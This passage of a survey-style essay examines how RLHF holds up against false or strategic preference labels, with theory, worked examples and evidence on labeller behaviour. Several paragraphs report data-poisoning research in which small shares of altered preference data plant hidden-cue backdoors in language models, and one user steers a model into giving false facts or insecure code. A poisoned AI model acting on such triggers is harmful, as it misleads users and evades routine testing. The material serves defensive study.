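where $s$ is the number of false labels and $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ the number of prompt-response combinations. The error vanishes if $s$ grows more slowly than $n$, for example from 100 false labels in 10,000 to 1,000 in a million. But a liar among 20 labellers always supplies 5 per cent, however many comparisons each person makes. The constant is also large. If the caps on rewards and error terms are both 1, the bound is about 28 when 1 per cent of the labels are false, and the squared error could never exceed 8 anyway.

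The theorem sets $\lambda=1/n$. At this value, raising $\delta_i$ above zero always increases the penalty more than it improves the fit, so every error term stays at zero and the method reduces to the ordinary MLE. The theorem therefore does not show that the error terms help. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, note the same threshold for their own version, which adds pessimism and a penalty on long answers. They also correct a formula under which the probabilities of the two possible labels did not add to 1. The correction does not change the fitted rewards.

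The case for the error terms therefore rests on experiments, in which Bukharin and colleagues tuned the penalty. They trained three simulated robots on labels with three kinds of error, each at three levels, and their method beat the ordinary loss in 26 of the 27 combinations of robot, error and level. One kind of error flipped the clearest comparisons. With 6 per cent of labels flipped this way, a four-legged robot achieved 0.88 of the performance from training on the true rewards under the ordinary loss, and 0.92 under their method. With 25 per cent flipped, both methods largely failed, reaching 0.21 and 0.26 respectively.

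They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on existing human labels without adding any false ones. A second model compared the responses with those of the starting policy. In dialogue, the robust version of direct preference optimization (DPO) won 64.1 per cent of the time and the ordinary version 59.9 per cent. For summaries, the figures were 62.1 and 57.7 per cent. Each test used 800 prompts, so the standard error of each figure is about 1.7 points.

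The method gave non-zero error terms to 1.2 per cent of the dialogue labels and 10.8 per cent of the summary labels. The judging model's choices differed from these labels more often than from the rest, which suggests that many of these labels were mistakes. But the model's choices would also differ from those of sincere labellers with unusual tastes.

### Newer defences

Some later methods try to predict which labels are false. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the probability that each pair is mislabelled from properties such as response length. Its method performed better than ordinary DPO and several robust variants at every error rate tested. This approach works if errors follow a pattern that the model can learn.

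Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, limit the effect of false labels without trying to find them. In their linear version of DPO, flipping a label changes its contribution to each training step by a fixed amount, proportional to the difference between the two responses' features. Developers can calculate this amount in advance and remove or downweight the $K$ pairs where a flip would matter most. Labellers cannot influence which pairs are chosen, since the calculation ignores the labels. However, these pairs also have the largest feature differences, which often makes them the most informative about people's preferences.

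Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 comparisons with 30 per cent of the labels flipped. They measured how far the trained policy was from one trained on clean labels. When the flips hit the most influential pairs, removing those pairs cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Removal helped much less against an attack aimed at a particular policy, cutting the distance from 0.130 to 0.118 when both versions had the same extra penalty. With fewer false labels, the loss of honest data could outweigh the benefit of removal. The developers must also know an upper limit on the number of false labels, because the guarantee fails if they set $K$ too low.

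When labels arrive during training, a method can give less weight to uncertain comparisons. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, obtain a bound in which $C$ false labels add a term proportional to $C$ to the total regret. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) shows that without such weights, errors that add up to $\omega$ over $K$ rounds can increase regret by about $\omega\sqrt K$, which is a hundred times $\omega$ after 10,000 rounds.

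### Several agents

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the contamination model to several agents, such as self-driving cars that share a road. Each comparison of two trajectories has one label per agent, and an attacker may alter a share $\varepsilon < 1/2$ of the comparisons.

The aim is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent would gain by switching alone. Nika and colleagues measure how far the learned policies fall short of this by adding up what each agent could still gain by switching. With $n$ agents, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of false data, and data that cover every direction, their bound on this total is nearly proportional to $n\varepsilon$. If the data cover only an equilibrium and departures from it by a single agent, the bound is of order $n\sqrt\varepsilon$. With four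 agents and 1 per cent false data, $n\sqrt\varepsilon$ is 0.4, before the bound's other factors are included.

Neither algorithm is practical, because finding a Nash equilibrium is too hard in general. Nika and colleagues therefore give a much faster algorithm for a weaker goal, a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the agents follow a shared random plan and none would gain by opting out before learning its assigned action. The bound is again of order $n\sqrt\varepsilon$. These equilibria concern how the trained agents act, so they do not give the labellers a reason to be honest.

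### Twenty labellers

Protection against a few false labels can fail when everyone has a reason to lie, as in the following example. Twenty labellers each compare all six pairs of four outputs and always choose the one they rank higher. Eight rank them A, B, C, D, six rank them B, A, C, D, and six rank them C, A, B, D. The developers pool the labels and always use the output with the highest fitted reward, which is the one with the most wins. Each labeller gets a reward of 3 if that output is their first choice, 2 if it is their second, 1 if it is their third and 0 if it is their last.

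| | A | B | C | D | Average true reward from the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | 48 | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.4 |
| One supporter of B lies | 46 | 40 | 32 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Everyone lies | 24 | 24 | 32 | 40 | 0 |

The liar in the second row reports B, D, C, A to make A look worse. This falsifies 3 of the 120 labels, but A still wins. No single labeller could change the winner, whatever they reported. A method that trims six labels would remove some of the false ones, because the least plausible labels in the data are the claims that D beats A and that D beats C.

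In the third row, everyone puts their favourite first, D second and the favourite's strongest rival last. Half the labels are now false, and D wins although everybody likes it least. Trimming makes this worse, because the least plausible labels are now the true ones in which A or B beats D. D would win whichever six labels the method removed, and one labeller going back to honest reporting could not change the result.

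The pooled method does not discourage these lies. A single supporter of B gains nothing here by ranking A last, but would gain if A's lead were smaller. Together, B's six supporters could make B win by falsifying 18 labels, or 15 per cent.

Suppose the developers use a random dictatorship instead. With honest labels, expected welfare is 2.04, which is 15 per cent below the best possible. The lies in the table would not change this, because everyone still ranks their favourite first. But if a supporter of B ranks D first to do harm, the system picks D with probability 1/20, and expected welfare falls to 1.94. The saboteur's own expected reward falls by 0.15, and the same lie would have no effect under the pooled method.

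### The guarantees compared

| Method | What may be false | What the guarantee limits | Size of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming with pessimism (Mandal and colleagues) | A share $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons | Lost welfare | Between nearly $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ |
| Error terms (Bukharin and colleagues) | $s$ of $n$ labels | Squared error in the rewards | Of order $s/n$, plus sampling error |
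| Removing influential pairs (Yang and colleagues) | $K$ of $N$ labels | Error in each training step | Of order $K/N$ |
| Several agents (Nika and colleagues) | A share $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons | What the agents could gain by switching policies | Of order $n\varepsilon$ or $n\sqrt\varepsilon$ |
| Median of weights, with a box for each confidence set | Any number of labellers' reports | What a labeller can gain by misreporting | Of order $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ labels each |
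| Random dictatorship | Any number of labellers' reports | What a labeller can gain by misreporting | Zero |

A limit on lost welfare does not limit how much a liar can gain. If two outputs are almost equally good on average, a few false labels can switch the system from one to the other. Average welfare hardly changes, but a labeller who strongly prefers the second output may gain a great deal. Limiting the gain from lying also does not limit the damage a saboteur can do, although rules such as the median do restrict each person's influence. Under averaging, even one self-interested liar can destroy nearly all the welfare in the worst case.

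### How few false labels can change a language model

The effect of false labels depends heavily on which ones are false. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped randomly chosen labels in the training data of two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Swapping 16 per cent of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses in the smaller model, while the larger one required 33 per cent. When 30 per cent of the labels were false, most of this gap remained if the swapped labels came from the clearest comparisons, but it nearly disappeared if they came from the closest ones.

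Ordinary quality checks may miss such damage. Swapping 10 per cent of the labels at random lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Labellers may not notice swapped labels either. Wu showed 50 people responses they had rejected as if they had chosen them, and they did not object in 91 per cent of 200 cases.

Deliberate attacks need far less data. In experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model, *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) found that altering 1 per cent of the data, chosen for its influence on training, had more than twice the effect of altering 5 per cent at random. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier studies in which altering 0.5 per cent of the data, or flipping 0.3 per cent of the labels, was enough to manipulate a model.

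In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 language models with up to 32 billion parameters. They altered 3 per cent of the preference data so that models would mention a particular company or political topic whenever a hidden cue appeared in the prompt. On average across four such targets, the frequency of these mentions rose by less than 1 percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most vulnerable. Larger models were not consistently safer. Without the cue, most models behaved almost normally, so routine testing could easily miss the change.

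In a second test, Fu and colleagues altered 5 per cent of the data, this time by reversing labels and adding a cue to the prompts. When the cue was present, helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, but honesty scores fell by less than 12. On one model, a version of DPO designed for noisy labels reduced the average damage only from 30.0 to 28.6 points, while another training method, IPO, reduced it to 22.7.

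Most of these attackers could do more than an offline labeller, who cannot edit prompts or responses. Systems that learn from their users are more exposed, because users both write the prompts and rate the answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes how a single user with no other access could lead a model to give false facts or insecure code to everyone else.

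## Whether real labellers act strategically

The theory of strategyproof RLHF assumes that some labellers will misreport their preferences if doing so gets them a system they prefer. Most of the evidence on this comes from related settings, such as laboratory games, music players and paid online surveys.

### A laboratory test

In *Strategic behavior in regressions*, Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz (2012) tested two line-fitting methods with 96 students in Valencia. Each student had a public income and a private true value, which was the income plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2. Groups of eight reported their values, a computer fitted a line to the reports, and students earned more the closer the line came to their own true value. Half the students faced least squares, which rewards exaggeration, and half faced the resistant line, which is strategyproof.

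Over 48 rounds, reports were on average 2.79 away from the truth under least squares and 1.32 away under the resistant line. The true slope was 1, and the fitted slope averaged 0.80 under least squares and 0.96 under the resistant line. Students earned 12 per cent more per round under the resistant line, although least squares would have served them better if everyone had been honest.

The experiment made lying easier than offline labelling does. The instructions for least squares included an example in which somebody raises their payoff from 0.7 to 3.9 by reporting 2.3 instead of 10, and the students saw the result of every round. But students also misreported under the resistant line, where lying could not help them. Some of those lies were harmless, because a false report on the same side of the line as the true value doesn't move the line. Still, a strategyproof rule doesn't guarantee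 honest reports, and welfare bounds that assume honesty may not hold even when nobody has a reason to lie.

### People who know that they are training a system

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 10 dollars and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. They told about half of 213 participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. This half rejected more offers of 3 dollars or less than the other half. In a second experiment, participants rejected such offers about as often when only strangers would meet the AI as when they would meet it themselves. They rejected these offers without knowing how the AI would learn from their choices, but each rejection cost them at most 15 cents. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of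 AI training on human decision-making*, report five studies in which people changed their behaviour to instil habits they wanted into an AI.

These experiments show that people care about what they teach an AI, but not that they would lie to it. Participants gave up money to show the AI how they wanted it to behave. Labellers do much the same when they report their preferences, so someone with this motive could answer honestly. A strategic labeller reports a preference they don't have because doing so brings the AI's behaviour closer to what they want than an honest answer would.

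Some users of recommendation systems do behave strategically. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and gave 750 people different accounts of how it learned their tastes. Those who believed it mainly tracked likes and dislikes used these buttons 11.7 times on average, against 6.4 for those who believed it tracked listening time. People who expected personal recommendations at the end also gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than people who did not. In a survey afterwards, nearly half described adapting their behaviour on real platforms. Some said they ignored things they liked so that the platform would not show them too much similar content.

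Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that what people were told about the algorithm mattered more to those who expected recommendations. It should have if people were trying to improve their recommendations, so this result fits the strategic explanation less well. Extra clicks also don't necessarily misrepresent what a listener likes. And a listener who trains a personal playlist gets the whole benefit, whereas a labeller usually has only a small influence on a model that everyone shares.

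### Lying to get paid

Many people who do paid online tasks will lie when it earns them money. In *MTurk Character Misrepresentation* (2017), Sharpe Wessling, Huber and Netzer first asked roughly 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, about themselves and what they owned. Later they offered paid studies that were open only to people with certain characteristics. In the first survey, 7 per cent of workers said they owned a kayak. Of the 146 people who later completed a study for kayak owners, 83 per cent had earlier said they did not own one. Across six such studies, between 24 and 83 per cent of participants had changed an answer to get in. When workers had nothing to gain, at most 4 per cent changed their answer.

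These figures don't mean that most workers lie. In the kayak study, about 121 of some 930 workers without a kayak, or 13 per cent, claimed to own one, though others may not have seen the offer. These impostors outnumbered real owners because real owners were rare. Chandler and Paolacci (2017) likewise warn in *Lie for a Dime* that impostors can make up a large share of responses when researchers look for a rare group.

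The workers lied about themselves to get a job and had no interest in the study's results. Such lies matter most under rules that give some people more say than others. If only doctors may vote on medical queries, people can gain influence by claiming to be doctors. Strategyproofness does not prevent this, because it covers only false preferences.

### Attempts to steer deployed systems

In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations with Twitter users. Some users deliberately taught it racist and antisemitic language, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. This is the best-known attempt to corrupt a deployed chatbot, but the users did it through conversation rather than ratings.

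This evidence includes no confirmed case of somebody giving false preference labels to steer a deployed RLHF system. To support the premise that labellers misreport, Hao and Duan cite Mechanical Turk workers who lie in screening questions and weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain. Neither group was labelling outputs for RLHF. But strategic labelling would be hard to confirm even if it were common, because a false label looks like a sincere one from somebody with different tastes.

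### Why paid labellers may pose little threat

Most paid labellers have little reason to care how the model turns out, and good reason to give the answers their employer wants. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, in 2022, its researchers wrote the instructions and answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), the researchers tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. Labellers also seldom know how the developers will combine their answers, and each supplies only a small share of the data.

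These arguments give more reason to doubt that a lone liar would succeed than that one would try. The participants in the ultimatum game tried to influence an AI without knowing how it learned. Screening can also miss a labeller who lies selectively. Suppose someone agrees with the researchers on 80 per cent of ordinary comparisons but on none of the political ones, which make up 5 per cent of the total. Their overall agreement is 76 per cent, so they pass, while a sincere applicant with unusual tastes who agrees 70 per cent of the time fails. Anthropic's researchers chose not to screen for agreement in 2022, although they banned a few workers whose data were very poor.

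Screening also gives labellers a new reason to misreport. A labeller who prefers short answers but knows the researchers like long ones can keep the job by choosing long ones. This pulls the model towards the researchers' tastes. A rule that limits labellers' influence over the policy does not remove this incentive.

### When labellers have a stake

Incentives change when feedback comes from people who will use the system or live with its effects. Chatbot apps already collect ratings from their users, who have more at stake than paid labellers and are not chosen by the developers. A public consultation open to everybody may attract mainly people with strong views.

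Interest groups can also coordinate. In the earlier example of 10,000 labellers with evenly divided preferences, a lone liar could change the winner 0.8 per cent of the time under averaging. A campaign of 100 liars could shift the total by 200, twice the total's standard deviation, and change the winner about 48 per cent of the time. Since the campaign's side would have won half the time anyway, it would now win about 98 per cent of the time. If opinion leaned against it by 0.1 on average, the campaign would need about 500 liars for an even chance of winning.

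The threat of strategic labelling therefore depends more on who supplies the feedback than on how dishonest people are in general. Carelessness is probably the larger problem with a small team of supervised contractors. But developers should expect organised campaigns in an open vote on how a chatbot should discuss abortion, even without a documented precedent.

### Labels that do not express a preference

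Labellers can only misreport a preference they actually have, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels don't reflect one. They studied two datasets in which people gave scores out of 100. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. They compared pairs of very similar items scored by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20 per cent of the pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36 per cent were.

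One person gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing. In PRISM, the researchers examined 44 cases in which someone scored an identical exchange inconsistently. They attributed 25 to people having no opinion, 14 to people forming an opinion as they answered, and four to problems such as careless reading. Only one seemed to reflect a real but unsettled view.

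As noted earlier, PluriHarms found that removing inconsistent annotators reversed 18.6 per cent of majority verdicts on harm. The more consistent half of the annotators gave higher harm scores than the rest.

A defender of the standard model could treat a missing opinion as indifference, in which case the Bradley-Terry model would predict a coin toss and such labels would cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistent labels lean towards lower harm scores. Part of that pattern may come from the scale, because somebody who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Scores may also be less stable than choices between two options. In the kidney study, people seldom changed their answer when a comparison came up again. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether removing inconsistent labels produces better reward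 models.

If they are right, strategyproofness guarantees less than it seems to. A labeller whose answer depends on the wording has no single true parameter, so comparing honest labelling with lying has no clear meaning for that labeller.

Filtering out inconsistent labellers could also make strategic ones more influential. A campaigner may have no view on which of two answers about tax policy is better written, but can always pick the one that favours their party. If five of 100 labellers do this, and all five remain after the developers remove the 50 least consistent, their share doubles to 10 per cent.

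### What a label is for

Whether a label is a misreport also depends on what the developers want from it. Coyne distinguishes three roles for labellers. They may extend the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, so that their choices count because of who the labellers are and not because the choices are correct. Coyne argues that labellers can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developers agree to be bound by their choices.

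| Role | What the label should express | What counts as a misreport |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the developers would choose | Choosing anything else on purpose, including one's own favourite |
| Evidence about facts | What the labeller believes is true | Stating something one does not believe |
| Evidence about a community | What the community prefers, or the labeller's own view as one of a sample | Giving a false forecast, or a false view of one's own |
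| Authority | What the labeller wants the system to do | Claiming a preference one does not have |

Suppose a labeller likes a chatty answer better than a formal one, but knows that the developers and most of the public prefer the formal one. Choosing the chatty answer is honest if the labeller has authority, but a misreport if the job is to extend the developers' judgement or to predict public opinion. In its instructions for InstructGPT, OpenAI asked labellers to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that this left unclear whose standards they should apply.

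Kleine Buening and colleagues define both misreports and welfare by the labellers' own rewards. Their theory therefore suits labellers who have authority, or who report their own views as a sample of the public. It does not suit labellers who judge on the developers' behalf, because the developers can check those labels against their own and overrule any they dislike. On factual questions, developers can give more weight to people whose earlier answers proved right.

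Misreporting is also less clearly wrong when labellers have authority. Citizens have the right to vote tactically, and labellers whose choices bind the developers may have the same right. The objection is that tactical labelling gives more influence to people who understand the aggregation rule, which undermines the equal say that justified the labellers' authority.

Coyne recommends using different roles for different questions: extension for matters of style, evidence for factual accuracy and offensiveness, and authority for political controversies. Labellers are also likely to have the strongest motives to misreport on political controversies. But developers can't screen those labellers for agreement with the developers or with one another, because that would remove the independence and variety of opinion that give the labellers their authority. Developers would have to rely on the aggregation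 rule to discourage lying.
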